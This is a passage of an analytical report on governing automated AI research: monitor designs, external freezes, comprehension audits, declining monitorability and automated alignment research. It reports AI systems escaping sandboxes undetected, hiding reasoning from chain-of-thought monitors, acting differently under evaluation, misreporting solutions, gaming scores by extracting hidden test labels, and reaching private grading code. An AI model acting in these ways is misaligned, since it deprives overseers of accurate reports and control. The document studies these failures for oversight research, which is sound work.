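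How well the monitors catch dangerous actions depends heavily on the initial sorting. Suppose each monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent. If both monitors check every action, a dangerous one gets past them 0.25% of the time. Now suppose the second monitor checks only 10% of routine actions. A dangerous action that people had wrongly put in the routine tier would get through about 4.5% of the time, or eighteen times as often. The assumption of independence is optimistic, since models from different companies learn from much of the same material.

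*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more theoretical reason for keeping the controls outside the system. It argues that a self-modifying program can rewrite any safeguard within its "write perimeter", meaning everything it can change, so an enforceable limit must lie outside that perimeter. The paper recommends a human veto, regular outside audits, and keeping the gate physically and administratively separate from the system. The argument for placing the limit outside the perimeter seems sound, but it does not establish that every gate needs a person, because a fixed gate that the system cannot alter would also lie outside. People are needed to decide what the gate should permit and to answer for that decision.

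A freeze also repairs nothing. Gong and colleagues point out that restoring a physical system's software is a separate task from containing the consequences in the world. The two tasks are also separate for an agent that has already entered another company's computers.

### The five test incidents

Ginns and colleagues tested the structure on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each modelled on behaviour that AI systems have shown in experiments. The structure would have stopped three of the incidents before they took effect, but would not have stopped the other two in time.

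The two misses show that the design does not guarantee prevention. They are limited evidence of how often it would fail, because five chosen cases cannot give a failure rate and its designers also ran the tests. A structure like this is probably weakest when harm builds up over many actions that each look acceptable, or when every reviewer overlooks the same flaw. Even then, it can limit the damage if someone later notices the problem, freezes the run and uses the outside record to trace what the fault affected.

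A test on paper also assumes that each part works as described. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) offers some evidence from a much smaller, existing system in which AI agents write software and a loop improves the agents' written rules from project to project. Humans approve changes to the rules, and every change has a named author, a reason and an approver. Some gates still failed silently, and the recurring causes were mundane, such as stray spaces and differences in file format between computers. The paper recommends an independent tester who did not write the gates.

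The CLTR structure needs a similar trial before anyone relies on it. Developers could run it on a real research project, insert harmless faults without telling the monitors, and measure how many faults the monitors catch, how often they stop good work and how long each release takes.

### Other ways to sort work by risk

The structure sets the level of scrutiny for each action, while other proposals classify the whole system or development process. The two approaches can give very different results.

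The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, is trying to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell the two apart and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines RSI in two parts. First, an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code in a way that makes it meaningfully more capable. It then uses the improved version to make further improvements. A model that speeds up one piece of training code would meet at most the first part. If this led to a more capable successor that took over the work, the process would start to meet the second.

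The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) expects recursive self-improvement (RSI) to emerge through many compounding improvements, not a single breakthrough, which makes any threshold hard to set. When IST started its project on RSI in August 2026, there was no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The definition therefore helps a company identify RSI but does not yet help it decide how to respond.

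Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) counts a system as RSI only if it makes lasting changes to the mechanisms that produce its intelligence, gets better at doing so with each round, and faces limited human gating. On this definition, a developer whose staff properly review every material change is not doing RSI. The definition describes the risk reasonably well, but it would be a poor trigger for a legal duty, because a company could avoid the duty by having someone approve changes without reading them. The article's practical question for managers is better: can the system change its code or training from one release to the next without a person reviewing every important change, and could the company reconstruct those changes from its logs?

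A Chinese proposal goes further and sets requirements for each of five levels of autonomy. It appears in *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"), an essay from the newspaper Economic Observer that the technology site Huxiu republished in July. The essay criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for starting from a model's abilities and the risk of catastrophe, and for lacking separate controls for the parts of the recursive loop.

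| Level | What the AI does | What the scheme requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research and development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Automatically optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and modifies structures | Limits on resources and permissions, and compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research and development process | A special licence and continuous audit |
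| 5 | Performs full RSI | In principle, no unsupervised development; the strictest safeguards and joint international evaluation for every experiment |

Four gates accompany the levels. A capability gate restricts an AI's permission to modify itself and do original research, and a resource gate controls its use of key resources. An evaluation gate divides the stages of the loop so that no single system can complete them all. A deployment gate requires human approval for every major change. The essay also calls for tamper-proof experiment logs and liability insurance matched to the level.

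Among the essay's examples, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, seems to belong at level 2 because it depends on a scoring function that people write. HyperAgents, from researchers at Meta, seems closer to level 3 because it can modify the agent that modifies other agents, although people still supply its computing power and test environment. A large developer would have projects at several levels at once, so each project would need its own level. A single level for the whole company would be either too strict for its coding assistants or too lax for its research agents.

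The CLTR and Economic Observer schemes differ most clearly on small changes in sensitive places. Suppose a coding assistant, following an engineer's instructions, edits one line of the software that scores a successor's safety tests. Under the Economic Observer scheme this is ordinary assistance, so level 1 would add no limits, although the deployment gate might catch the edit if someone recognised it as a major change. The CLTR scheme would require a written case because the edit alters an evaluation. Suppose instead that an agent invents and runs a thousand small experiments that are all easy to undo. The Economic Observer scheme would probably put the agent at level 3 and require outside testing, while the CLTR scheme could treat most of its actions as routine.

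CLTR's approach looks better for deciding which changes need approval, because a small edit to an evaluation can do more harm than a lot of autonomous work that can be reversed. The five levels are more useful for deciding which projects need a licence or an outside auditor before they begin, so a regulator could use both.

### What the delays would cost

Automatic checks may add little time, but human review takes up more of each development cycle as the cycles get shorter. A two-week review takes about 8% of the cycle if a company trains a successor every six months, but nearly half if it trains one every month. GovAI warns that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The pressure to shorten reviews would then be greatest when each review mattered most.

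Pesce (2026) argues in *Delayed Neutrons* that delay makes self-improvement governable. Most neutrons in a nuclear reactor appear almost instantly, but a small fraction arrive later. Operators keep the reaction dependent on the late ones, which slows it enough for them to control. In Pesce's view, delays in AI development similarly give institutions time to act, but these delays are shrinking. If Pesce is right, the delay that human sign-off adds is both a drawback and its main benefit. The argument is strong for successor models and other changes that are hard to reverse, but it does not justify making every small experiment wait.

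The human effort required may not fall with practice either. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* found that the effort of running its gated loop "did not decline by itself" and recommends tracking it explicitly.

### False alarms and the people who handle them

False alarms could be a bigger problem than planned reviews. Anthropic's agents already make about a billion decisions a month. If a monitor wrongly froze work on one in a million of them, it would cause about 1,000 false freezes a month, or 32 a day. If each freeze took an hour to lift, the external panel would need more than six full-time people for Anthropic's false alarms alone.

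Most of the freezes they review would be false alarms. If ten of those billion decisions were dangerous and the monitor caught them all, only about 1% of the freezes would be justified. Someone who has released ninety-nine harmless runs may not check the next one closely.

Anthropic relies on automatic screening to cut its roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week to the few dozen that reach a person. Under the CLTR rule, no automatic system could release a freeze, so a monitor that froze work for every flagged transcript would overwhelm the panel. The monitors would need a high threshold for a full freeze and a milder option for other cases, such as holding one action or sending it to the escalation team while other work continues. A higher threshold would miss more real problems, so developers would need to measure both false alarms and missed problems in a trial before they could set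 it sensibly.

Staffing the panel would be hard even with few alarms. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes four or five full-time staff, because a week has 168 hours. They would need to understand frontier training well enough to judge why a monitor raised an alarm, yet have no stake in the company's success. Many people with that knowledge work for the developers. Reviewers' limited time and understanding would also constrain every other human sign-off in the structure, including those inside the company.

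### Letting a rival's model inside

The second monitor would see some of a developer's most valuable secrets, including planned changes to its training methods. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes the developer would be willing, or legally required, to give the monitor access.

The panel could run the monitor on computers it controls, so that the rival supplies the model but receives none of the data. This would protect secrets better than giving the rival's staff access, but it would not remove the conflict of interest. A company could gain if its model froze a competitor's work too readily, and two companies that monitored each other could both benefit from leniency. The panel would have to test the monitors on known cases and compare their decisions.

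An openly downloadable model would avoid dependence on a direct rival, but it might not be capable enough. Ginns and colleagues argue for a closely matched monitor because a weaker one could not check everything. A somewhat weaker model might still be useful for a limited job, such as reviewing written cases for changes to training.

### If a company refuses

The hardest problem is what to do if a company refuses to obey the panel. The company owns its computers, so it could resume the work outside the agreed structure. The external record would show a suspicious gap, but only a body with legal powers could compel the company to stop, and the government body at the top of the structure does not yet exist.

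The political conditions for creating an independent public authority in the United States look poor, at least under the current administration. In the opinion article *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. The government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, so the panel could not assume that it would have the backing of an independent authority.

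A contract could give an external panel release authority without new legislation, but the company might end the agreement if a freeze became expensive. Ginns and colleagues reject a moratorium as the immediate answer because it would need agreement and verification across every leading developer. By contrast, one company could adopt their structure alone and become safer, though it would face delays that its competitors avoided.

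A developer could start with the internal controls without anyone's permission. It could set risk tiers, route research agents through a gateway, require written justification for changes to training and evaluations, and make a named person approve each successor. To keep a copy of its records outside the company, it would need only a willing custodian. Others could keep a run frozen against the company's wishes only if the company gave up its power to restart the run or a government took that power away.

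## Keeping people able to understand the work

A human sign-off is useful only if the person signing understands the change well enough to find a good reason to refuse it. Otherwise, their approval can make things worse, because colleagues will assume that a person has checked the change. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They also warn about "moral crumple zones", an existing term for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control.

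Some staff at the leading developers say they are already losing touch with the work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that human researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of model-driven research, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." When Claude leads a task at Anthropic, people only supervise and approve the work, and they can do both without understanding the result.

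### The four recommendations of 2025

In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line: no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It remained unclear what would count as meaningful approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, took up the problem after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They recommended that frontier developers, meaning those building the most advanced models, do four things:

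1. Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, even when AI does most of that work.
2. Have robust tools to detect internal agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting training runs that nobody authorised.
3. Quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from internal models.
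4. Protect critical software from theft by outsiders, staff or the AI systems themselves.

The first two recommendations should be in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that as the point where losing the agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If losing half the staff halves output, a company reaches this point once AI more than doubles what each person produces. Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold boost in March 2026, so the company is probably past this threshold even if they were far too optimistic. The other two should be in place before agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help, a stage they may never reach.

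Developers and governments have adopted parts of the last three recommendations. Anthropic's software screens its agents' transcripts, which covers some of the second. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The third recommendation is broader because it also covers dangerous abilities that a company notices before anything goes wrong. Developers have strengthened their cybersecurity too, but in July OpenAI's agents still reached private grading code on the company's computers. Developers and governments have made the least progress on the first recommendation. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes human understanding a condition for continuing development, and no frontier developer publishes a measure of it.

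### More changes than people can read

A made-up example shows how quickly review can fall behind. Suppose a developer has 200 reviewers who can each read 20 changes a day properly, at about 24 minutes per change, for a total of 4,000. If agents produce 10,000 changes a day, people read 40% of them. If output grows to 40,000 with the same number of reviewers, they read 10%. Getting back to 40% would take 800 reviewers, and reading everything would take 2,000.

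Bodkin and colleagues looked for this strain in AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. A drop of roughly this size would occur if reviewers wrote as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code.

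About 80% of the changes without detected AI use still received a formal human review, the same share as in 2024. Reviewers seem to look less closely at these changes, though fewer comments could partly reflect cleaner code. For accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the review rate fell below 30%. This is only suggestive evidence about frontier developers, whose private work may be quite different.

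### Ways to stretch human review

The response that takes the least work is to read a random sample. With 40,000 changes a day, the reviewers in the example would have a 10% chance of reading any particular change. Sampling works well for widespread problems, but it will usually miss a fault that appears only once. If the same fault appears in 50 changes, the chance of reading at least one of them is over 99%.

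Reviewers could instead read only the consequential changes, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's risk tiers would allow. If 5% of the 40,000 daily changes are consequential, the 200 reviewers could read all 2,000 and spend twice as long on each. Sorting is again the weak point, and software would probably have to do it at this volume. If the software wrongly marks 2% of the consequential changes as routine, 40 a day go through unread, and these may well be the ones whose importance is hardest to see.

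AI-written summaries would let each person review far more work, but reviewers would then depend on the summaries being accurate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes quick and tentative tests in which Claude Fable 5.2 misreported its solutions. The numbers it gave differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what the code did. The model's descriptions were so convincing that peralice at first suspected a bug in the graders that had flagged it for cheating.

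A model's search of the raw records can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-run search for cases where Claude might have reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. But the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, and Anthropic discovered the gap only while assembling records for METR. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken one person more than 75 years of full-time work, so people could not realistically have done it themselves.

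A company could also slow its output to match what people can review. In the example, it would accept 4,000 changes a day and give up the other 36,000, which would be very hard to sustain if rivals didn't slow down too. The limit would be easy to weaken. Agents could bundle ten changes into one, or managers could ask each reviewer to read 200 changes a day, leaving less than two and a half minutes for each. The company would still need a way to check that reviewers understood what they approved.

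### Auditing what people understand

Comprehension audits are meant to check that people still understand the work. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it for up to about 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The work could be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and may involve hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it, however much of it AI did. A closed loop, with no person directing the work, could not pass because nobody could answer the auditors' questions.

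The depth of understanding required depends on the subject:

| Subject | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the software, and the process followed | Thorough understanding, including the reasons for important decisions |
| Key findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity, including with anomalies and failures |
| The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

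A team passes if at least one member can answer adequately on each important aspect, so nobody has to understand everything. It fails if it has one critical gap or a pattern of weak answers in an important area. A team with a gap in a less important area can receive a conditional pass. There is no numerical pass mark. A team can be wrong about the science and still pass if it understands what it did. The company should write the thresholds and consequences into its safety framework beforehand, so they are harder to bargain over after a bad result.

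During the meeting, staff may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose answers. Otherwise a model could supply a fluent explanation that nobody in the room understood. Human understanding is supposed to be a check on the models, which it can't be if it depends on them. AI help may also weaken understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well.

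The audit tests what people knew when they approved the work, so they get too little notice to cram and must say when an answer relies on something they learned later.

Auditors would carry out a limited number of audits each period, some chosen at random and others aimed at work that looks poorly understood. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%, and raising it to 99% would take 90 audits. So a modest programme could detect a general loss of understanding, but would probably miss an isolated case.

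After a failed audit, the company must pause work on the contribution and pause the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use. The pause lasts until the team fixes the problem and the auditors verify the fix. An executive is responsible for meeting the deadline, and the restrictions stay in force during an appeal. If failures recur or affect critical systems, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Individual staff face no discipline, which gives them less reason to bluff.

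Nobody has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with no binding consequences, in which two auditors would conduct at least 22 audits. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting onboarding and arranging access. That seems like a small commitment for a frontier developer.

The pilot would test whether auditors agree at least 90% of the time. But if they found no gaps, nobody could tell whether staff understood their work well or the audit was poor at finding gaps. Including a few people who had deliberately approved work without reading it would help distinguish these explanations. A binding version would have a further weakness, because the company's own engineering and research leaders would enforce the pauses.

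### Systems that no single person understands

Engineers already rely on systems that no single person fully understands. Nobody knows every part of an airliner, and most programmers have never read the compiler that turns their code into machine instructions. It might seem unreasonable to expect AI developers to understand their systems more fully than this.

Comprehension audits allow for this by letting a team divide up the knowledge. Every part of an airliner has an engineer who understands it and can explain it to an investigator, but automated research could produce parts that nobody has ever understood. The audits would also stop knowledge from disappearing as staff leave. If the expert on an important system left, the remaining team would have about two months to relearn it before losing permission to build on it. Another weakness of the comparison with compilers is that compilers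 change slowly and have had years of testing by many users, whereas an agent's change may be a day old when the next change depends on it.

The objection is stronger for the models themselves. Nuclear operators must also pass tests of their knowledge to be licensed, but the theory behind a reactor is well understood, and deep learning has no equivalent. The audits therefore can't require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does. A team could pass without knowing that the model it trained has a dangerous tendency. Even so, if the tendency were discovered later, people could trace it only if they knew what data went in, what changed and which results looked odd.

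Some researchers want to fully automate AI research, including the reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues would require human oversight until a strong safety case supports removing it. Such a case would be hard to make if people could not tell what the models were doing.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Monitorability is the ability to tell what a model is doing and why, and there is growing evidence that it is declining. Developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. The monitor reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text the agent writes as it works. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of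 the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

One reason is that models can now do harder reasoning without writing it down. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models could only solve six-minute problems this way. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would see none of this reasoning. Newer models are also better at leaving specific content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

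AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off.

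OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to expect monitorability to decline further. Stronger base models and some changes to their architecture improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models can both make a model better at controlling what it writes. Automated development uses both kinds of training, so it could make successors harder to monitor. This is a problem for OpenAI, which calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases and has proposed making it the first threshold test.

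Tests may also become a worse guide to ordinary behaviour. In AISI's pre-release testing, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, though this doesn't show that it acted differently as a result. Anthropic's own audit, which examined the model's internal activity, provides more direct evidence. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about how those choices changed.

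In one of peralice's tests, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. If the same pattern holds on other tasks, safety tests will make newer models look better behaved than they are in everyday work.

Giving evaluators more access may not solve this. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that disclosure works when the obstacle is secrecy, as with proprietary software that advises judges on sentencing. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess that software if its owner gave them access. Disclosure helps much less when a system changes its behaviour because it detects an evaluation. Rost offers this as a hypothesis from six cases, and the recent results on test awareness fit it.

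Monitoring still catches a lot of misbehaviour. In the sandbox tests, the monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity logs, their written reasoning stayed transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. AISI expects monitoring to remain most useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

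## Using automated researchers for safety work

Reversing that decline would take new research, and few people can do it. One proposal is to give the work to AI. If agents can speed up the research that makes models more capable, they might also speed up research on alignment, which means making models act as their developers intend. Safety research could then keep up with advances in capability.

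### From Superalignment to an automated researcher

The idea became a company plan in July 2023, when OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) quotes the plan's goal as "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then scale up with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI gave the team four years but disbanded it within a year, after both leaders left in May 2024. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he has worked on automating alignment research.

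OpenAI revived the goal in a broader form in autumn 2025. The Decoder reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to build an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. When OpenAI announced the intern in September 2026, it said the next system would work on both "deep learning and alignment", with improvements building on each other.

OpenAI planned in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher, but its 2026 plan is for a general AI researcher that can also do alignment, so the same system will make models more capable. Whether safety keeps up then depends on how good the agents are at each kind of work and how much computing power the company reserves for safety. OpenAI says it "cannot assume" that alignment will keep pace. Its agents also still need a lot of help. Someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of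 their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The best-known test of automated alignment research is Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which agents closed 97% of the performance gap and two human researchers closed 23%. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, stands in for the person. It labels the training data, with many mistakes, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

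Gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A score of 0.23 then means the student reaches 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%.

Wen and colleagues used open models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two human researchers tuned four published methods. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at about $22 per agent-hour.

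The agents designed their own experiments, and could share findings on a forum and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In earlier trials, a fixed workflow had worsened their results because it pushed them into full-scale training before they had tested their ideas in small experiments. But the group improved faster and finished with higher scores when each agent began with a different, loosely worded line of research. Without these starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas.

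The gains only partly transferred. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not elicit the larger model's judgments well, but they also say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they worked on.

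The agents cheated too. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On the coding data, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The team had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment. Unlimited submissions also let the agents tune their methods to the test, so 0.97 probably overstates what they achieved.

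### Ten failures that can be scored

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered more familiar faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They devised ways to retrain a small open model and tested the results on three to five public benchmarks.

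The overall score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that left even one benchmark at its starting level scored zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

On all ten problems, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in open-ended audits where another model tried to provoke bad behaviour. Gains from training against a single benchmark did not generalise, so using a variety of tests seems to matter a lot.

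For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The conditions favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The cost difference is easier to interpret. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a person. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not change how well they did.

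### How good the agents are at research

Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve, which much safety research lacks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a better idea of how much this matters by measuring how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. The model only describes each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out. The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks in AI development, and each run gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and their best attempt became the baseline.

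A model's "compute multiplier" is 2 if it needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that takes the expert 20. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly they reach a good result rather than its quality.

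Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, which made them more like ordinary research. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were so few tasks, and the comparison favored the experts, who had been able to see their scores. It is still the result most relevant to safety work, and it suggests that models lose much of their advantage when they have to decide what counts as progress.

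The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a truly new component, though none of the experts' submissions did either.

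*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness if a company wants agents to review research as well as produce it.

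An example from the previous round shows how this could go wrong in safety research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' output. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities. The same mistake in a test for dangerous abilities could make a model look harmless.

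Choosing what to study seems harder still. Anthropic's AI Safety Taste Evaluation tests the ability to pick the better of two safety research proposals. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. There are only 92 comparisons, so the model's true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

### Why automation may favour capabilities

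Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research. A program can check the answers to coding and mathematics problems, so agents have a clear target and developers can train on the same problems. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define, let alone score. A model may also recognise a safety test and behave well only during the test. Some alignment questions are conceptual, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

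Suppose agents can take over 80% of the labour in capability research but only 40% in alignment research, and they do their share almost instantly. The remaining human work then limits the speed of both, so capability research runs five times as fast as before (1 ÷ 0.2) and alignment research only about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). Adding more agents would not close this gap. To close it, the company would need three times as many people on the remaining alignment work, assuming that the work speeds up in proportion to the number of people.

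Lermen's claim that models cannot fake high performance on capability tests is less convincing. The weak-to-strong agents found several ways to inflate their scores, and OpenAI's agents retrieved private grading code. But users will probably notice fairly soon if a coding model performs worse in practice than on tests, while a model that only appears aligned could keep appearing aligned until it has an opportunity to do real damage.

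### Whether people can check the results

The main reply is that some safety work can be scored, as the ten failures show, and that checking an idea can be much easier than coming up with it. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner made checking easier still by having each agent write a short paper about its method before seeing any results. A monitor then rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper's description. They consider this kind of work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a fix works, so success doesn't depend on a tired reviewer spotting a plausible but wrong argument.

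The amount of work to check could still be overwhelming. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly ten thousand times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. People could skip most of it if they could check the finished method on its own, as they can with a fix for sycophancy, but they would need to read much more if the result were an argument that a model is trustworthy, because any step could contain a flaw. Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward only outcomes, agents will produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

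AI overseers could do some of the reading, but Lermen points out that a reliable, aligned overseer is one of the things alignment researchers are trying to produce. Weak-to-strong supervision is partly meant to avoid this circularity. If it worked in general, people could use their own imperfect judgments to train much stronger models for research that can't be scored automatically. The failed transfer to Sonnet 4.0 suggests this is still some way off.

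Benchmark gains may also mean less on frontier models. Most of the follow-up experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and Lermen cites evidence that larger open models are better at recognising evaluations. Training a frontier model to do well on safety benchmarks might partly teach it to recognise them.

### Clune's case for open-ended self-improvement

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune argues that self-improvement can make AI safer. Clune works on open-ended algorithms, which keep generating new challenges instead of pursuing one fixed goal, and recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to build self-improving AI. One of his examples is Rainbow Teaming, which sorts attack prompts by topic and style and keeps modifying them to find effective attacks of every kind. Another, Automated Capability Discovery, has a model invent tasks that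 reveal surprising abilities and failures. Developers can then train away the weaknesses these methods find, much as ReSI does with the attacks it saves.

This addresses a weakness of fixed benchmarks, which cover only the failures that someone thought to include. But the system still has to recognise a failure when it finds one, which is fairly easy when a model gives instructions for making a weapon and much harder when it produces a slightly misleading research result. Clune also acknowledges that open-ended algorithms bring risks because they are creative and can surprise the people who run them.

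Clune argues, in part, that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be involved. If so, that is a good reason to develop these methods, but it does not show that the methods find and fix problems faster than self-improvement creates them. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement, though others hope it will produce a breakthrough in alignment.

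Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest a more modest arrangement, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and people refine the best ones. That seems worth doing now, given how cheap the agents are. It would also make tests the scarce resource, and Wen and colleagues already think that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. A company that automated the search without putting more people on the tests would mostly get better at fixing failures it could already measure.

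## Capability thresholds and safety cases

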